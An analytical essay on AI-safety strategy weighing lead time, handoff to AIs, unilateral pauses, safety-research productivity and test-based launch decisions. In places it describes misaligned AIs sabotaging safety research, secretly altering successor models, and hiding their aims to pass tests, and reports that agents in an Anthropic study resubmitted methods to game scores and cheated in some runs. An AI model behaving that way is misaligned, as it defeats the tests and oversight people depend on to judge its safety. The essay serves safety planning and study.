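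Greenblatt has proposed that once AIs are capable and trustworthy enough to take over from human experts, we should aim for more than three years before competition forces anyone to build substantially smarter systems. This is compatible with Redwood's more optimistic estimate of the lead needed, which would probably be enough after a good start, whereas three years would leave time to correct a poor one. But if one month already gives a 90 percent chance of success, a developer should not accept more than a 10 percent early risk to get the rest of the three years.

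For a lead of one to twelve months, the *AI 2040* roadmap judges that accepting some early risk of losing control probably lowers the total risk, because it leaves more time to make the handoff safe. It also says that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan. When the chance of success is that low, the formula justifies a large early risk if the extra time would help, but it would not justify the same risk for a developer that already had an 80 percent chance of success.

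Greenblatt expects the handoff under these conditions to be quick and possibly "janky". In a comment on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a writer of the Redwood post argues that it may be right to give up control even when there is a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. Suppose that chance is 30 percent, scheming always leads to failure, and a handoff to AIs that are not scheming succeeds 60 percent of the time. The handoff then has a 42 percent chance of success overall, which is better than an alternative with a 25 percent chance but worse than one with a 50 percent chance.

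The developer can start by letting AIs decide only those matters where it has good reason to trust them, while people continue to make strategic decisions. A partial handoff saves less time than a full one, but it can have a much lower *c*.

### When the extra time brings less safety than expected

The calculations so far assume that the developer uses the lead for safety. In practice, it may keep improving capabilities instead. If it uses the lead with probability *u*, the largest acceptable early risk becomes

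1 − *s*₀/(*us*₁ + (1 − *u*)*s*₀).

If the chance of success is 25 percent and an extra year would halve the odds of failure, the limit on acceptable early risk is 37.5 percent, provided the developer is certain to use the year. If there is only a 50 percent chance that it will, the expected chance of success after gaining the lead is 32.5 percent, and the limit falls to 23 percent. A 30 percent early risk, acceptable if use were certain, would then lower the overall chance of success from 25 to about 23 percent.

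A developer has several reasons not to keep its promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on optimism about AI, and that American companies and officials fear losing the frontier to China if they slow down alone. Redwood Research expects developers to be biased towards building stronger models, possibly using safety as an excuse. Critics cited by DigiconAsia point to Anthropic's weakened pause pledge.

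Specific rules can raise *u*. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Such a rule makes the pause harder to skip, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will use those days well.

The early and late risks may also be correlated, which can make the trade better than the formula implies. Suppose a company's AIs are equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. With more lead, a launch succeeds 70 percent of the time if they are aligned and 10 percent if they are misaligned, or 40 percent on average. If the early risk is 40 percent in both cases, the overall chance of success is 24 percent, slightly below the 25 percent without the trade.

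But if all the early danger comes from misaligned AIs, the same average risk means an 80 percent chance of early failure when the AIs are misaligned and none when they are aligned. The overall chance of success is then 36 percent, because most futures that fail early would have failed later anyway. The developer can accept more early risk if it has good evidence that the danger is concentrated in this way.

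Misaligned systems can also sabotage the safety work that the developer wanted the extra time for. The *AI 2040* roadmap ranks this second among dangers before handoff, behind AIs secretly altering their successors. The developer may not notice the sabotage, and may later trust a misaligned system because of false results.

Suppose a year of research by AIs would raise the chance of success from 25 to 40 percent if the work is sound, but lower it to 5 percent if they sabotage it. With no early risk, the year is worthwhile if the chance of sabotage is below 43 percent. If relying on the AIs also adds a 20 percent early risk, that limit falls to 25 percent. Independent checks can make sabotage less likely, but they use up some of the extra time.

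### Letting a rival overtake

Some people reject these trades and argue that a developer should stop even if a rival overtakes it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* proposes that Anthropic halt capability work for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify the pause, and ask others to join. Rivals would probably not catch up much in that time, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made statements suggesting they would stop if others did.

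The essay's main evidence that one company can influence others is Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model immediately. Afterwards, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a national AI safety institute. But Anthropic had specific, easily understood concerns about Mythos. As one commenter points out, a pause over less definite dangers might not send the same signal, especially if the company resumed without much progress.

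The *AI 2040* roadmap considers a more permanent version, in which the leader stops building stronger models, works only on safety, and gives its results to whoever overtakes it. The roadmap says company leaders would almost certainly refuse. It also says that a company has a selfish motive to believe its rivals would not use the safety methods, and that stopping may plausibly look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight.

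Whether stopping raises the chance of success depends on how others respond. As before, *s* is the leader's chance of success and *q* its rival's. Suppose stopping has a probability *g* of starting a general slowdown that succeeds 72 percent of the time, which is Lifland's estimate for a verified slowdown. Stopping is better if

0.72*g* + (1 − *g*)*q* > *s*.

If *s* is 25 percent and *q* is 20 percent, a 10 percent chance of starting a slowdown is enough. If *s* is 60 percent, that chance has to be at least 77 percent.

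The essay argues that it hardly matters who leads. If a capable AI can solve alignment when asked, any leader will ask it to, since no leader wants to lose control. If alignment is extremely hard, every leader will fail. But alignment could instead be just hard enough that only a careful developer succeeds, which would put *s* well above *q*.

According to Fudan University, Anthropic replied that a company that pauses alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so leading companies should slow down together. A commenter on the essay calls a unilateral pause a "one-time-only irreversible move" with little chance of leading to a global pause. Another commenter thinks a unilateral pause would be more likely to work later, when researchers at more companies are worried.

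Waiting to pause risks irreversible failure in the meantime, but it may make the pause more likely to start a general slowdown. Suppose *s* is 25 percent, *q* is 20 percent, and the chance that a pause starts a general slowdown is 10 percent now and 20 percent in six months. Pausing now gives a 25.2 percent chance of success, and pausing in six months gives 30.4 percent if no irreversible failure happens first. The company should therefore wait only if the chance of such a failure during those six months is below 17 percent.

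The strongest case for stopping may rest on responsibility, because many people think causing a catastrophe is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose that if the leader stopped, a rival would overtake it without slowing down, and that the chance of failure is 75 percent if the leader continues and 80 percent if the rival takes over. Someone at the leading company who considers a catastrophe caused by their own company more than 7 percent worse than one caused by a rival should still want to stop. If the leader's chance of failure were only 40 percent, that person would have to consider it more than twice as bad to want to stop.

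## Deciding when the pace of safety progress is unknown

The value of an extra year depends on how much danger a year of safety work removes, which nobody has measured. According to Gan, Amodei argues that current AI has greatly increased what safety researchers can achieve, but a developer can't calculate a launch date from that claim. Researchers have measured how well particular methods fix particular faults, but a developer still has to judge how far those results apply to superintelligence.

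### What automated researchers can fix

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research with little human help. In this August study from Anthropic, teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to fix one fault in a small open model. The ten faults were:

- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
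- obeying harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks)
- following instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- lying under pressure
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking)
- hiding uncertainty

Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to improve their methods for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and they couldn't train the model on a stronger model's answers. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

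For all ten faults, the top method improved the model's score on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly remained when another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation. But the improvement did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience, for ideas on seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' best result also came from about 150 attempts, so it probably benefited from lucky scores.

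These results suggest that AI can greatly speed up work on faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works. But the greatest danger from superintelligence may come from faults that no benchmark detects. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice. The developer would then launch a misaligned system, confident that it was safe. This could happen even if the AIs doing the research were not trying to sabotage it.

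Converting a benchmark score into hazard also requires knowing how much of the danger comes from measurable faults. Suppose new methods remove 80 percent of the hazard from those faults. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe then falls to 24 percent if the faults cause all the danger, but only to 67 percent if they cause a quarter of it. The study doesn't estimate that share, and its 48-hour runs can't show whether a second month of research would achieve as much as the first.

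### When a developer cannot limit both danger and delay

A government might promise to keep the monthly danger from AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year so that a rival can't overtake it. Gan shows that no rule lets the government keep both promises if safety research is too unproductive.

In Gan's example, the ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. Without safety research, merely using the final model of the takeoff would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling (a hazard is a rate, so it can be greater than 1). Reducing it to the ceiling takes log₂ 57, or about 5.8, halvings.

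If a company put all its compute into safety research, one halving would take 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months in total (using unrounded figures). It has 30 months, because takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more. Let *a* be the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's assumed value, which reproduces the AI Futures Project's illustrative risk figures. The minimum time is then 17.2/*a* months. If *a* is below 0.57, this exceeds 30 months and no rule can keep both promises.

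Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because this calculation leaves no compute for building the final model. Gan therefore tests a plan in which the company does only safety research for 12 months and then develops its models at the original speed. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so the company has four times as much after the first year. Capability research that would have needed half of the company's compute at the start then needs only an eighth, and the company uses the rest for safety.

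This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. At exactly 0.69, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers get no service for 30 months. If productivity is at least 1, the company can spend just 7.5 months exclusively on safety research and then serve customers while it develops the final model. Gan's results don't show whether another plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

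A government that can't rule out a productivity of 0.5 has to weaken one of its promises. It could extend the permitted delay from 12 months to at least 16, because the company would need at least 34 months. Or it could keep the 12-month limit and raise the ceiling to at least 0.082 a month. A workable plan would probably need more than these minimums.

The thresholds depend heavily on whether early safety knowledge remains useful. If half of it loses its value by the end of takeoff, a strategy of learning first requires a productivity of at least 1.07. The thresholds stay the same if the risk at full speed is below 75 percent, provided the government lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. Gan cites a 25 percent estimate for misaligned AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.

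### Fixing the delay or fixing the risk

A rule can fix how long development takes and let the risk depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. For example, Gan considers requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which slows capability research by a known amount. A ceiling on monthly hazard instead makes companies slow down until they comply, however long that takes.

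The table compares the two kinds of rule, each set to cause a 12-month delay if productivity is 1. Every row assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay with minimum compute shares | Risk with minimum compute shares | Delay with a monthly ceiling | Risk with a monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
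| 0.5 | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

When safety research is weak, the ceiling makes catastrophe more likely than full speed would. It keeps the monthly danger low, but the company spends so many more months with dangerous models that the total danger rises. Even in the original example, a hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly, but it could still conflict with a limit on delay.

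Minimum shares do better in this comparison partly because they add safety compute from the start, while the ceiling adds it only when a company has to slow down. The comparison also assumes that low productivity does not change the risk at full speed. If low productivity does raise that risk, a productivity of 0.5 brings it to 93.5 percent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88 percent, but this takes 33 months of lead.

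A fixed delay suits a leader whose rival is a year behind, because the leader can't wait 25 or 52 months. The leader still has to decide in advance whether to go ahead if the risk remains high when the delay ends. If an international agreement has removed the threat from rivals, a limit on total risk makes more sense, because the parties can postpone the date. Minimum shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models.

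### Adding safety research without delay

A developer that can't delay at all can still move compute from customers to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) calculates how much this helps if capability research keeps half of all compute throughout.

If the company raises safety research from 5 to about 15 percent of its compute throughout takeoff, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. For the same loss to customers, the company can lower the chance to 51 percent by starting with more than a third of its compute in safety research and returning to 5 percent by the time it is halfway up the capability scale. Early research protects against more of the later danger. It also takes less from customers, because the company has less compute and weaker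 models to offer them at the start.

The fall in risk from 75 to 51 percent is slightly less than one halving of cumulative hazard. It depends on Gan's assumed productivity, on early knowledge remaining useful, and on the danger ending with takeoff. It also assumes that the company follows the rule and that its safety work doesn't speed up its capability research. The same approach lowers a full-speed risk of 25 percent to 14 percent. If customers gave up 34.5 percent of the services instead, a 75 percent risk would fall to 36 percent.

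A regulator may be able to choose a fixed division of compute before it knows how productive safety research is. Gan compares rules across 13 possible safety technologies. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the best compromise comes within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator would choose from the same set of fixed rules. Productivity therefore hardly affects the choice of rule, though it still affects how much danger remains.

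The compromise does worse if safety work also advances capability. In that case, at the 11.5 percent limit and if customers can use all the compute freed after takeoff, the compromise can leave the risk up to 5.9 points higher than an informed choice would. For this decision, a regulator should first study whether safety work has this side effect, because knowing that would eliminate the loss. Knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

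### Launching according to test results

A developer can also leave the launch date open and decide based on test results. Bostrom models this for a system that is ready to launch but has an unknown chance of causing a catastrophe if launched. The initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later.

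The developer tests the system each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the risk that remained at the last test. If the current risk is *r*, the system fails with probability *r*, so a dangerous system can pass by luck. After each test, the developer updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule, which multiplies each possibility's previous probability by the chance of the observed result if that possibility were true, then rescales the products to add up to 100 percent.

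The average risk across the seven possibilities is 50 percent before any safety work and falls to 40 percent by the first test. Passing that test lowers the developer's estimate to 24 percent, while failing raises it to 64 percent. After two tests, the estimate is 13 percent if the system passed both and 56 percent if it failed both. Without test results, the estimate at that point would be 32 percent in either case, so a developer choosing a fixed date would treat both systems the same way.

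Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last possible decision, comparing an immediate launch with waiting for more safety work and test results. Under this policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing tests and waits if it keeps failing them. If the initial risk is not very high, the developer usually launches within a year or two. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The gains are small, partly because the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

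These tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at measuring moderate risks. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 10 percent or a 20 percent risk. A pass has a probability of 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so after one pass the probability that the risk is 10 percent is

0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 percent.

The pass has raised that probability by only three percentage points. If the risk stayed the same, the system would have to pass 19 independent tests in a row before the developer could be 90 percent sure that the risk was 10 percent. Two passes would be enough to distinguish a 10 percent risk from an 80 percent risk with the same confidence.

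In this model, a developer also learns more slowly when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls at a rate of 2 a year, as in the earlier example of a finished system, a new test comes about every six weeks, but at a rate of 0.1 a year, the tests are more than two years apart. A developer whose research stalls should therefore look for evidence that doesn't depend on further safety progress.

The calculation also assumes that misaligned systems don't hide their aims during tests. Suppose an aligned system passes 95 percent of the time and a misaligned system that hides its aims passes 90 percent of the time. If both are equally likely before testing, ten passes in a row raise the probability of alignment only to 63 percent. More tests of the same kind would add little, so the developer needs a test that a misaligned system is much less likely to pass, even when it hides its aims.

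### Choosing without a single estimate

A developer that is unsure how productive safety research will be can work out what it would do at the low and high ends of a plausible range. If it would do the same thing at both ends, it doesn't need a better estimate before acting. By Gan's formula for the value of a month, a pause at the start of takeoff lowers risk even if safety research is only 2 percent as productive as assumed, while a pause in month 15 helps only if the research is more than about half as productive as assumed. Uncertainty about productivity is therefore a further reason to pause early, provided that the dangers at full speed are roughly as Gan describes.

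When a rival is close behind, whether the leader should pause can depend on how much a month of safety work reduces risk. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of succeeding at alignment and its rival has a 20 percent chance, and a month's pause raises the rival's chance of overtaking from zero to 5 percent. The leader thinks a month of safety work would remove between 1 and 8 percent of its 40 percent risk of failure. The pause lowers the overall chance of success by 1.6 percentage points at the low end of that range and raises it by 1.0 point at the high end. It breaks even at about 5 percent, so the leader needs evidence about whether a month of work would remove more or less than that.

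If the leader thinks the two ends are equally likely, it should not pause without more evidence. Learning from a study which end is right would raise the expected chance of success by about 0.5 percentage points, because the leader could then pause only when a pause would help. But if the leader stopped for a week to do the study, the added risk of being overtaken would cancel almost all of that gain. It should therefore measure productivity before it has to decide whether to use its lead.

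A developer could measure the pace of safety progress by training hidden faults into a copy of its latest model and asking another team to find and remove them without knowing what they are. Repeating the exercise for several months would show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. It would also test the search for unknown faults, which the Anthropic study did not. Planted faults may still be easier to find than natural ones, so the developer should treat the result as an optimistic estimate.

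The developer should decide how to respond before seeing the results. In the Anthropic study, agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training, so they couldn't change the explanation to suit the score. A company could likewise write down which results would make it pause, how long the pause would last and who could order it. In the example above, a low result would mean seeking a joint slowdown instead of pausing alone. Even 0.4 points a month is nearly five points a year, well above the 1.4 points needed to justify waiting for the sake of people now alive.

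A written rule should also cover inconclusive results. If the company can't tell whether a month removes 1 or 8 percent of its risk, it should pause alone only if it considers the higher figure at least 61 percent likely. Setting that threshold in advance makes it harder for managers to treat every unclear result as permission to continue.

### Signs that the process is not working

The clearest warning is a series of tests that never changes a launch date. Bostrom points out that testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. If a company says each of its systems carries a 20 percent risk, they should fail about one in five of the tests in his model. The chance of ten passes in a row would be only 11 percent, so a company that sees such a run should check whether its tests are too easy or its risk estimate is too high.

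Repeated attempts can also make a dangerous system look safe. A system with a 50 percent chance of failing each test has an 87.5 percent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. If the company reports only the pass, outsiders will think the system is much safer than it is. Some of the agents in the Anthropic study similarly resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating of some kind in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. A company should publish every attempt and have someone outside the development team check for reruns.

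Another bad sign is an estimate of how productive safety work is that rises whenever the schedule gets tighter. If a company says that a month of safety work removes 2 percent of the risk, then says 6 percent when a rival gets closer, it should be able to name an experiment that justifies the change. The company should also be suspicious if all its evidence of progress comes from faults it already knew how to measure, since that progress could continue without reducing the risk from hidden misalignment.
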